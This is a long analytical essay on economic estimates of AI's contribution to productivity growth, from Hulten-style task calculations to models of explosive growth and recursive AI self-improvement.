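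Both calculations use the same two events, but the first assumes that jumps arrive with time and the second that they arrive with economic growth. The second is more plausible, since a larger economy has more people and resources to try new things, but two events can't establish it. Hanson's own attempts to date the start of the next era show the difficulty. He got 1976 or 1996 when he assumed that each era lasts for a similar number of doublings of total output, and 2067 or 2075 when he counted only the growth of the dominant way of producing.

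The inference also holds only if whatever caused the earlier jumps still operates. In many economists' models, the Industrial Revolution could happen only once. Farming economies ran short of land, and when technology had advanced far enough, firms switched to methods that needed much less of it. That switch can't speed up growth again in an economy that has already made it.

Kremer's loop, by contrast, could produce further acceleration, but only if the supply of inventors grows with output. That supply grew with output while prosperity led to larger populations, but stopped doing so when prosperity began to lead to smaller families. Another acceleration of this kind would require a new source of invention that expands as the economy grows. AI systems might be such a source, since they might be able to invent and a richer world can build more computers to run them on.

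## What AI could add by making existing tasks cheaper

Most economists estimate how much AI will add to growth by starting from the work people do now, because past growth rates can't answer the question. They estimate how many tasks AI could make cheaper and by how much, then work out what the savings add up to for the whole economy. Published estimates range from less than 0.1 to about 2 percentage points of extra growth a year, although most use the same short formula with different inputs.

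### Hulten's theorem

Suppose an economy spends 5 of every 100 dollars on bookkeeping, and software makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The same books now cost 4 dollars, which leaves workers and machines worth 1 dollar free to make something else. Output rises by about 1 percent, or 5 percent × 20 percent. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that this multiplication works for a whole economy, however complicated the links between its industries:

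gain in total factor productivity = share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

The theorem assumes competitive markets, where prices reflect costs, and is exact only for small cost savings. For large savings, the result also depends on how easily the cheaper tasks can replace others.

For AI, economists usually split each of the two terms in two:

gain = exposed × adopted × labour saved × labour's share

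"Exposed" is the share of output that comes from tasks AI could do or speed up considerably. "Adopted" is the share of those tasks where using AI pays. "Labour saved" is the cut in labour costs where AI is used. "Labour's share" is the part of a task's cost that goes to workers rather than to buildings and equipment.

### From 0.07 to 0.7 points a year

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, which first circulated as a draft in April 2024. The estimate uses four inputs. The first, 19.9 percent, comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged in 2023 which tasks a language model could make much faster. The second, 23 percent, comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how often American firms would profit from using AI for tasks that involve looking at images. The third, 27 percent, is the average gain in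 two experiments, one with customer-service workers and one with professionals doing writing tasks. The fourth is labour's share, 57 percent.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070

Productivity is therefore 0.7 percent higher after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The result is low mainly because the first two inputs together imply that AI will change only 4.6 percent of the economy's work in a decade.

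Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, he argues, the right decision depends on the circumstances, and there is no objective measure of success for a model to learn from (draft abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, 2024).

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept the formula and labour's share but changed the other three inputs. The table shows these changes one at a time.

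| Step | Exposed | Adopted | Labour saved | Labour's share | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.199 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.7 percent |
| More exposed tasks | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 2.1 percent |
| Wider adoption | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 4.6 percent |
| Larger savings | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 6.8 percent |

The result is 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's. Aghion and Bunel also got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points by combining the lowest values they found in the literature, and then the highest.

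They have the better case on adoption. Using the 23 percent figure for ten years assumes that AI won't get any cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also projected that if costs fall by 22 percent a year, as the cost of computing did in the years before the estimate, using AI would pay in about half of the exposed tasks after ten years. If costs halve every year, it would pay in about 80 percent.

Their figure of 60 percent for exposed tasks is less secure, and it affects the result most. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. Two studies that rated individual tasks found 18.5 and 19.9 percent. Using 19.9 percent with Aghion and Bunel's other inputs lowers the gain to 2.3 percent after ten years, or about 0.2 percentage points a year.

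But the low ratings date from 2023, and AI can do much more now. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that low estimates of AI's effect on growth consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4. On a test it cites, which covers ten kinds of mental ability, GPT-4 scored 27 percent in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57 percent in 2025. The share of exposed tasks is probably well above 20 percent now, though nobody has shown that it is 60 percent.

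The third input differs because Aghion and Bunel included an experiment in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 56 percent. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because its programming task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel also counted the customer-service workers' gain at about 25 percent, the level it reached after a few months, rather than the 14 percent seen in the first month.

The AI company Anthropic put data on how people use its model Claude into the same framework and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026). The low end is at least ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

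### An estimate of 20 percent in a decade

A much higher figure comes from an experiment reported in December 2025 in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did typical tasks from their jobs, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract. Some worked alone, and others used one of 13 AI models of different ages and sizes. Each task took about 26 minutes and paid 15 dollars, or 30 if experienced professionals graded the work highly.

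Workers with AI earned 81 percent more per minute before bonuses, because they finished faster. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time for a task by about 8 percent. Merali projected this trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, when AI-assisted workers would produce 175 percent more per hour than unassisted ones.

Starting again from Acemoglu's 0.7 percent, assuming that firms use AI for every exposed task raises the gain to 3.1 percent. Replacing the 27 percent with the 81 percent from the experiment raises it to 9.2 percent, and replacing that with the projected 175 percent gives:

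0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

That is about 20 percent over the decade, or 1.8 points a year with compounding.

However, the formula requires a cost saving, whereas 175 percent is a gain in output per hour. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 36 percent of the original time to do the same work, so the saving is 64 percent. With that saving, the formula gives a gain of 7.2 percent over the decade, close to Aghion and Bunel's result. Even with the maximum saving of 100 percent, where AI does the labour in every exposed task for free, the formula would give only 11.3 percent.

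The difference is so large because the savings are no longer small. If people kept doing all tasks in the same proportions, productivity would rise by a little under 8 percent. If they shifted towards the cheaper tasks just enough to keep those tasks' share of spending constant, it would rise by 12 percent. Merali's 20 percent is correct if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 2, meaning that cheap tasks replace others very easily, but the long shift of spending towards services suggests an elasticity below 1.

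The experiment may also understate how much labour AI can save. Participants used a plain chat window, while current AI systems can also operate other software. Participants gained much less on tasks that required several tools, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. They also made the best models' work worse. Those models scored above 6 out of 7 on their own, but people using them scored about 4.3, about the same as people using weaker models. Firms that let AI finish such tasks by itself would save more labour than the experiment measured.

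### The World Bank's scenarios

The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (June 2026) applied the published estimates to the whole world. The Bank estimates that potential growth falls from 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s to 2.2 percent in the 2020s, and growth in total factor productivity from 1.4 to 0.8 percent.

In the baseline, productivity growth stays at 0.8 percent through the 2030s. Three scenarios add a gain from AI that begins in 2026 and lasts until 2039. The first adds 0.6 percentage points a year, the midpoint of published estimates. The second adds 1 point, in line with a 2023 estimate by Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs. They assumed that AI keeps improving, that firms across the economy adopt it, and that most workers benefit. In the third, "transformative" scenario, productivity grows 2.7 percent a year worldwide, matching the strongest ten years on record.

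The Bank assumes that each point of productivity growth adds one point to output growth. The last column of the table adds each gain to 2.2 percent, assuming potential growth would otherwise stay at its 2020s rate.

| Scenario | Productivity growth, percent a year | Gain from AI, points | Potential growth in the 2030s, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | – | 2.2 |
| Midpoint | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
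| Optimistic | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Transformative | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |

The midpoint gain would return productivity growth to its 2000s rate, but potential growth would still be about 0.8 percentage points lower than it was then. Slower productivity growth accounts for only 0.6 of the 1.4 points that potential growth has lost. The rest comes from slower labour force growth and weaker investment, which the scenario does not change. The World Bank's *The global economy in five charts* (2026) describes growth in this case as far short of the 2000s average, even if every country gets the full gain.

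In the transformative scenario, growth is faster than in the 2000s because the gain from AI is larger than the whole loss of 1.4 points. The World Bank's *Three trends that could unlock a golden decade for developing economies* (2026) says AI could bring the most prosperous decade since the 1970s, and Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, apparently had this scenario in mind. A gain of 1 point, which most forecasters would call optimistic, would probably not be enough.

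All three scenarios rest on two generous assumptions. The first is that poorer countries gain as much as rich ones, although few studies have measured AI's effect in poorer countries and most of those found smaller gains. The second is that the gains last 14 years, whereas most of the underlying estimates cover ten. If AI added 0.6 percentage points to annual growth for ten years from 2026, the boost would end in 2035 and average only 0.36 points over the 2030s.

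### Estimates from the IMF and the OECD

The IMF expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, depending on how quickly countries adopt it and how well prepared they are. The estimate comes from an update to the IMF's October 2025 forecasts, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The IMF put the gain for 2026 at up to 0.3 points. It also warned that if investors lost confidence in AI profits, a fall in share prices could cut growth by about 0.4 points.

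The OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?* applies the task formula industry by industry, with different speeds of adoption. It estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity. Labour productivity gains more because firms that become more productive invest in more equipment, which further raises output per worker. If capital receives a third of income and grows in step with output, a gain in total factor productivity adds one and a half times as much to labour productivity.

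SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain. The estimate for Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 points, because finance and information technology make up less of their economies and they adopt AI more slowly. The fastest scenario assumes that AI spreads as quickly as mobile phones did. Labour productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026), so an extra 1.3 points would roughly triple the growth rate.

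*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projected gains in 65 industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to US total factor productivity growth. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London used a different method, based on how much investment in software and data has contributed to growth in recent years. He estimated that AI could add as much as 1 point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe (MS2Discovery, *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*). His US figure falls within the OECD's range, so the size of the estimates doesn't depend entirely on the task formula.

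The OECD's latest estimate, from December 2026, is that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) describes this as the gain that adoption so far has made possible but that has yet to show up fully in the economy. The Business Times, less precisely, calls it a forecast. In most OECD and G20 countries, 60 to 75 percent of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10 percent use it for work every day. If the estimate covers only adoption so far, it should rise as more people use AI at work. But many firms still use ready-made tools for isolated tasks, and the OECD expects them to take time to reorganise their work and get the full benefit.

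### Level gains and lasting growth

All the estimates based on Hulten's theorem describe a one-time rise in the level of output. In Aghion and Bunel's central case, AI adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, leaving productivity about 7 percent higher than it would have been without AI. By the eleventh year, every firm that can profitably use AI is already using it, and growth returns to its old rate. Output stays about 7 percent higher permanently, but the gain averages less than 0.3 percentage points a year over 25 years and little more than 0.1 over 50.

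Earlier technologies followed this pattern. Aghion and Bunel compare labour productivity growth before, during and after the spread of electricity in Europe and of computers in the United States:

| Technology | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe | 1.8 percent (1899–1913) | 3.1 percent (1921–32) | 1.4 percent (1933–38) |
| Computers in the United States | 1.4 percent (1984–95) | 2.2 percent (1996–2007) | 1.0 percent (2008–17) |

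Aghion and Bunel base a second estimate of what AI could add over ten years on earlier technology booms, when productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points with electricity and 0.8 with computers. In both cases, growth then fell below its earlier rate. The slump after the 2008 financial crisis may explain part of the fall that followed the computer boom, but neither technology made productivity grow faster permanently.

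Better models can prolong the gain, but each improvement saves less than the one before. In Merali's projection, the time saved in an exposed task rises from 64 percent in the fifth year to 76 percent in the tenth, but the gain calculated from the formula rises only from 7.2 to 8.6 percent, because most of the labour cost has already gone. Extending AI to new kinds of tasks, including physical work, would add more, but this too would stop adding to growth once AI had spread to all of them.

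### How much of the gap to the Golden Age would AI close?

The IMF projects world growth of 3.1 percent in 2031, using purchasing-power weights, down from 3.5 percent in 2025. AI would have to add about 0.4 percentage points a year to offset that decline, and 1.8 points for growth to recover to the Golden Age rate of 4.9 percent.

The table adds each estimate to the projection for 2031. The World Bank's scenarios use market-rate weights, so the table adds those to 2.2 percent instead. The Golden Age figure is about 4.9 percent with either kind of weights. The table assumes that every country gets the gain, and it counts only productivity, not extra investment.

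| Estimate | Gain, points a year | Weights | World growth, percent a year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | purchasing-power | 3.2 | less than an offset |
| OECD, December 2026 | 0.2–0.6 | purchasing-power | 3.3–3.7 | about an offset |
| IMF | 0.1–0.8 | purchasing-power | 3.2–3.9 | offset, except at the low end |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 | purchasing-power | 3.8 | offset |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.0 | purchasing-power | 4.1 | partial recovery |
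| Merali, as published | 1.8 | purchasing-power | 4.9 | recovery |
| Merali, using the cost saving | 0.7 | purchasing-power | 3.8 | offset |
| World Bank, midpoint | 0.6 | market-rate | 2.8 | about an offset |
| World Bank, optimistic | 1.0 | market-rate | 3.2 | offset |
| World Bank, transformative | 1.9 | market-rate | 4.1 | partial recovery |

Most of the estimates imply that AI would offset only part of the slowdown. Only Merali's published figure would raise total growth to 4.9 percent, and it treats a gain in output per hour as a cost saving. Under the Goldman Sachs estimate, output per head would grow as fast as it did in the Golden Age, but that requires total growth of only about 3.9 percent.

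Extra investment would raise these figures. If capital grew in step with output, the gain Aghion and Bunel estimate would be about 1 point instead of 0.7, and the World Bank's transformative scenario would reach about 5 percent, enough for a recovery while that rate lasted. The IMF's range is already for output growth, so it needs no adjustment.

Two other corrections lower the estimates. If only the advanced economies benefited, a gain of 0.7 percentage points in their growth would add less than 0.3 points to world growth when countries are weighted by purchasing power, and about 0.4 points when they are weighted at market exchange rates. Official forecasts also already include some benefit from AI, so adding the full estimates to them counts part of the gain twice.

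A recovery also has to last for decades, but these gains last ten to fourteen years, so even the largest would restore the Golden Age growth rate only temporarily.

### New products and faster research

Estimates of what AI could add by making existing tasks cheaper leave out any product that people don't buy today. An economist using Hulten's theorem in 1900 could likewise have added up the savings from replacing gas lamps with electric light and steam engines with electric motors, but would have left out radio broadcasting, because nobody was spending money on it yet. New products need not all be improvements, however. The survey *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) notes that Acemoglu also considers AI uses with "negative social value".

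The method also leaves out changes in competition. Aghion and Bunel argue that the largest American technology firms helped productivity at first but grew so dominant that they discouraged new firms from entering their markets. Several of these firms already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, which could make the gains smaller than the formula's estimate.

The formula's largest omission is probably the value of scientific discoveries. It counts a scientist's work like any other task, so if AI makes that work 40 percent cheaper, the gain is 40 percent of what the economy spends on it. But the resulting discoveries can raise productivity in every other industry. Aghion and Bunel compare AI with calculus, which made rapid advances in physics possible, and with better glass polishing, which let people see microorganisms for the first time. They expect faster research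 to raise the growth rate permanently, not just for a decade, but can't say by how much. AI has already proposed millions of possible new materials, but researchers still have to test them in experiments.

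## How automating research and labour could make growth accelerate

Estimates based on the savings from making tasks cheaper imply a limit to what AI can add to growth, because the labour cost of a task can be eliminated only once. Another line of theory starts from the scarcity of workers and researchers. If machines could replace workers, people could manufacture labour, which could raise growth to a much higher but steady rate. If machines could also replace researchers, growth might keep accelerating.

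### Machines that can do all the work

In the usual model of production, output depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

If α is one third, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only 26 percent. Each new machine adds less than the last because fewer people are free to run it. Eventually all investment goes into replacing machines that wear out, so capital alone can't sustain growth.

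Now suppose machines can do everything that workers do, including building more machines. Labour drops out of the equation:

output = A × K

Doubling the machines now doubles output. If people invest a share i of output and a share d of the machines wears out each year, output grows at:

g = i × A − d

Suppose 100 dollars' worth of machines produces 50 dollars' worth of output a year, and 5 percent of the machines wear out. If people invest a quarter of output, growth is 0.25 × 50 − 5 = 7.5 percent a year. Investing half of output gives 20 percent, and investing 70 percent gives 30 percent, the threshold for explosive growth. Once machines that can replace workers have been invented, this growth requires no further inventions.

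The result depends heavily on A, which here measures how much machines produce relative to their cost, so the machines have to be cheap as well as capable. If 100 dollars' worth of machines produced only 20 dollars' worth of output a year, investing a quarter of output would just replace what wore out. Growth would be zero, and firms would keep employing people.

Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economics of automating nearly all work and found a robust result that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not cause it alone. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) likewise finds that growth could become explosive even in models where doubling every input only doubles output.

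If technology also improves, growth accelerates, because each machine produces more output to invest in new machines. In the first example above, with a quarter of output invested and A rising by 1 percent a year, growth rises from 8.5 percent to 21 percent after 70 years and 30 percent after 100. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe this as one kind of growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date.

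Looms, tractors and computers took over much work without making growth accelerate. In one simulation by Aghion, Jones and Jones, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People move into the tasks that are left, those tasks keep limiting output, and growth settles at a steady rate. Capital's share of income stays at about a third even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100 percent. The economists consider this case too extreme because automation is its only form of technical progress and existing machines never improve. But it explains how automation can continue for centuries while growth stays steady.

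### Machines that do research

In the equation for ideas, technology grows at the rate θ × S × A^(−β), where S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the long run, technology grows at about 1/β times the rate of research effort. With β at 3, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy, technology can double only if research effort rises eightfold.

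| Growth of research effort, percent a year | Growth of technology, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 26 |
| 120 | 30 |

Growth cannot reach the rates near the bottom of the table if only people do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They also estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by two-thirds each year, and improvements made after the main training run add roughly another threefold gain. Developers also keep building more computers to run the models.

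Such growth matters little while AI does only a small part of research. Suppose people supply 100 units of research effort, growing by 4 percent a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold a year. Total effort grows by 13 percent in the first year, 83 percent in the second and more than 400 percent in the third. AI's growth rate is the same throughout, but AI doesn't begin to rival people until the second year. Total research could therefore rise rapidly soon after a long period in which AI had little visible effect on it.

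MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI able to replace researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The equation for ideas allows a rough check. If technology normally advances by 1 percent a year and β is 3, the next century's worth of progress needs about 640 times as much research as the world does this year. Research effort growing by 80 percent a year would supply that much in ten years. AI's cognitive labour is growing far faster, so the conclusion holds even if the same amount of research comes to yield far fewer ideas, provided that AI can do all of the research and its labour keeps growing.

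This is a large proviso, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect progress to be uneven. Fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, would speed up most. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less because their experiments are slow or expensive.

Gradual automation of research would have a milder effect. In the version by Aghion, Jones and Jones, AI takes over a fixed fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, leaving the same number of researchers to concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and AI takes over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the effort behind each remaining task grows by about 3 percent a year. The number of tasks limiting overall progress also falls by 2 percent a year. With an elasticity of substitution between research tasks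 of one half, effective research effort therefore grows by about 5 percent a year instead of 1. If β is 3, technology then grows by about 1.7 percent a year instead of 0.3, as long as the number of computers and other machines doing the automated tasks grows faster than 5 percent a year. That would help offset the slowdown or even contribute to a recovery, but the growth rate would not keep rising.

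β may also differ between AI and people. Research gets harder partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before reaching the frontier. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that an AI might escape this limit by absorbing much more of what is known. Research also gets harder because people find the easier ideas first, and an AI would face the same shortage of easy ideas. Bloom and colleagues' estimate combines both effects, so β could be well below 3 for AI, but nobody knows how far below.

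### The condition for explosive growth

Automating both production and research creates a feedback loop. Machines produce output, some of the output pays for machines that do research, and the resulting ideas make every machine more productive. A similar loop operated until about 1880, with growing populations in place of machines.

Economists say such an economy has increasing returns. A firm that builds a second copy of its factory can double its output without any new ideas. If the world doubles all its machines and some of them do research, output doubles and technology improves as well. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

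Whether the loop is strong enough depends on how much of each kind of work machines do. Let a be the share of production tasks that machines do and r the share of research tasks. With a fixed number of people, the two halves of the loop are:

growth of K = i × A × K^(a−1) × L^(1−a) − d

growth of A = θ × K^r × S^(1−r) × A^(−β)

In the first equation, a lasting 1 percent rise in A eventually raises K by 1 / (1 − a) percent. Better technology pays for more machines, but each extra machine adds less unless machines do all the work. In the second equation, a lasting 1 percent rise in K eventually raises A by r / β percent. Multiplying the two gives the strength of one complete trip round the loop:

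γ = r / (β × (1 − a))

Growth is explosive if γ is greater than 1. Jones (2026) gives the proof in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, with an extra term for how strongly ideas raise output, which equals 1 here because A is total factor productivity. When γ is below 1, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and long-run growth depends on population. When γ is exactly 1 and population is constant, growth settles at a steady rate.

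If β is 3 and machines do all research and a third of production tasks, γ is 0.5. A 1 percent gain in technology then leads to further gains of 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on, for a total of 2 percent including the first gain. If machines do 80 percent of production tasks instead, γ is 1.67. A 1 percent gain then leads to further gains of 1.7 percent, 2.8 percent, 4.6 percent and so on, and the total grows without limit.

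The table shows the growth rate that each combination can sustain if population grows by 1 percent a year and β is 3.

| Production tasks done by machines | Research tasks done by machines | γ | Long-run output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | none | 0 | 1.5 percent |
| one third | all | 0.5 | 2.0 percent |
| half | half | 0.33 | 2.0 percent |
| half | all | 0.67 | 3.0 percent |
| 60 percent | all | 0.83 | 6.0 percent |
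| 80 percent | all | 1.67 | explosive |
| 90 percent | half | 1.67 | explosive |

Automating all research while leaving production unchanged adds only half a percentage point to long-run growth, although growth would be faster for a time while the economy adjusted. Only a narrow band of combinations in this table produces the recovery rate of 4.9 percent. Between the combinations that keep growth at about 3 percent and those that make it explode, changing the share of automated work by a few percentage points greatly changes the growth rate.

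The threshold is just as sensitive to β. If β is 0.5, a value Jones uses as an example, instead of 3, machines that do half of production and half of research give a γ of 2, which makes growth explosive. The equations also assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so that plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that people still do hold growth back, and a singularity requires machines to do everything.

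Even with full automation, growth could take decades to accelerate. The next table uses the earlier example of an economy in which 100 dollars' worth of machines initially produces 50 dollars' worth of output. A quarter of output goes into new machines, and technology initially improves by 1 percent a year. In the middle column, that rate stays constant. In the last column, machines also do the research, with β at 3, so technology improves faster as the number of machines grows.

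| Year | Growth if technology improves 1 percent a year | Growth if machines also do the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 percent | 8.5 percent |
| 20 | 11 percent | 15 percent |
| 30 | 13 percent | 23 percent |
| 40 | 15 percent | 49 percent |

When machines do the research, growth passes 30 percent after about 34 years instead of 100. In the equations, output becomes infinite around year 50. Economists call this a singularity, and it means only that the model no longer describes anything real. The dates depend on the starting values, and cheaper machines or a higher rate of investment would make them earlier.

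Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy found that many standard growth models predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. This matters because economists designed those models to explain the steady growth of the past century. Erdil and Besiroglu treat the agreement between models as fairly strong evidence for the prediction, but they say that anyone who credits growth mainly to good institutions should be less confident that more labour would be enough to cause explosive growth.

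Few economists forecast such an acceleration when asked about growth in general. In the most detailed survey Davidson could find, every expert put at least a 90 percent chance on average growth per head staying below 5 percent a year until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1 percent. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention AI, and they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey is better evidence of what economists expect by default than of what they would expect if machines could replace workers.

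*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several research sectors that help one another. For instance, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and just 5 percent of research and production elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

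That is far less than the automation required in the table above. Much of the difference comes from software, where research has so far had much higher returns than in the economy as a whole. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough, but how quickly it will do so remains uncertain.

### AI that improves AI

AI developers talk most about a narrower feedback loop, in which AI systems help to write better AI software and so become better at writing the next version. People call this recursive self-improvement, and the runaway version an intelligence explosion.

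Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest model. Once AI can do all AI research, more efficient software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same computers. If C is the amount of computing power and E is the efficiency of the software, the number of AI researchers is C × E, and efficiency grows at:

g(E) = θ × (C × E)^λ × E^(−β)

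Here λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β now measures how quickly AI software gets harder to improve. With C fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β. If efficiency first doubles in 12 months and λ exceeds β by 0.5, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If λ is instead 0.5 less than β, they take 17, 24 and 34 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI is doing all the work.

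Dividing the past growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort gives an estimate of the ratio λ / β. In the whole economy, a β of 3 implies a ratio of about one third. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that the efficiency of AI software has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which would put the ratio above 1. In that case, the first AI systems that could do all AI research might produce far more capable ones within months, without any new computers.

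Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone would sustain an acceleration. It gives about 65 percent for the loop in which AI designs better chips, and about 80 percent for the loop in which AI helps to produce more of them. These figures are judgements, but their order makes sense because building more chips of an existing design requires investment rather than new ideas, which get harder to find. However, building more chips takes longer than changing software.

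Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated how close AI developers are to the threshold while people still do much of the research. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because both software efficiency and research effort roughly tripled each year. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. A 1 percent gain in efficiency raises their measure of capability by about 6.5 percent. The condition is therefore:

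1 × e × 6.5 > 1

This requires e to be greater than about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Leading Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff went from getting no benefit from AI to working four times as fast over that period, their productivity rose by only 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback is getting stronger.

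The conclusion is sensitive to the estimates used. Cunningham and colleagues took the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study. They also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when improvements after the main training run are included. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent per point, so the estimated 9 percent would exceed it. Two other corrections work in the opposite direction. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and developers now use much more AI in research, which makes research effort grow faster and lowers the return to it.

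Rapid acceleration also does not have to end in a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the usual equations leave out the time needed to build each new AI system. Suppose every generation takes three months and multiplies efficiency by twice as large a factor as the last (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). Efficiency would be about 1,000 times as high after one year and almost 70 billion times as high after two, but still finite. It could become infinite at a definite date only if the time per generation shrank rapidly towards zero.

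Ord's argument makes predictions of a singularity less plausible, but it does not rule out extremely fast progress. Explosive economic growth, at 30 percent a year, does not require anything close to infinite intelligence.

### From better AI to faster economic growth

An intelligence explosion in software could leave economic growth almost unchanged. It requires AI that is good at improving AI software, while faster economic growth requires AI that is good at building houses, treating patients and running firms. Cunningham and colleagues call the first ability narrow and the second broad. Developers can test a faster training program within hours, and AI learns most readily from tasks that it can check in this way. Finding out whether a business strategy or a new medicine works may take months or years, and the data may not exist.

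If AI's narrow abilities improve rapidly while its broad abilities improve at their old pace, it will set records on software tests without doing much more of the economy's work. If AI could do only the tasks that early studies judged exposed to AI, even AI that is a thousand times as efficient would give output a one-time increase of only about 11 percent.

Physical work can also limit how much AI speeds up growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones consider a superintelligence that becomes unboundedly good at thinking but no better at physical tasks. If production needs both, output may rise only modestly. This changes if the superintelligence can also invent much better ways of doing physical work, such as cheap and capable robots. In their argument, the outcome therefore depends on whether intelligence can speed up innovation in the physical world, and the software loop alone doesn't show that it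 can.

On the evidence so far, AI capability has grown much faster than its effect on firms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. Some may have overlooked small gains, and past effects may be a poor guide to those of more capable systems. But the survey is evidence against assuming that each advance in AI software leads directly to higher output.

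Economic growth also feeds back into AI, since higher output can pay for more chips and data. This loop can start within the AI industry long before it shows up in world output. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. But most of the spending comes from investors who expect future profits, so it could stop if the wider economic gains don't arrive. Rapid spending on computers therefore reflects those expectations and is only indirect evidence that the loop is working.

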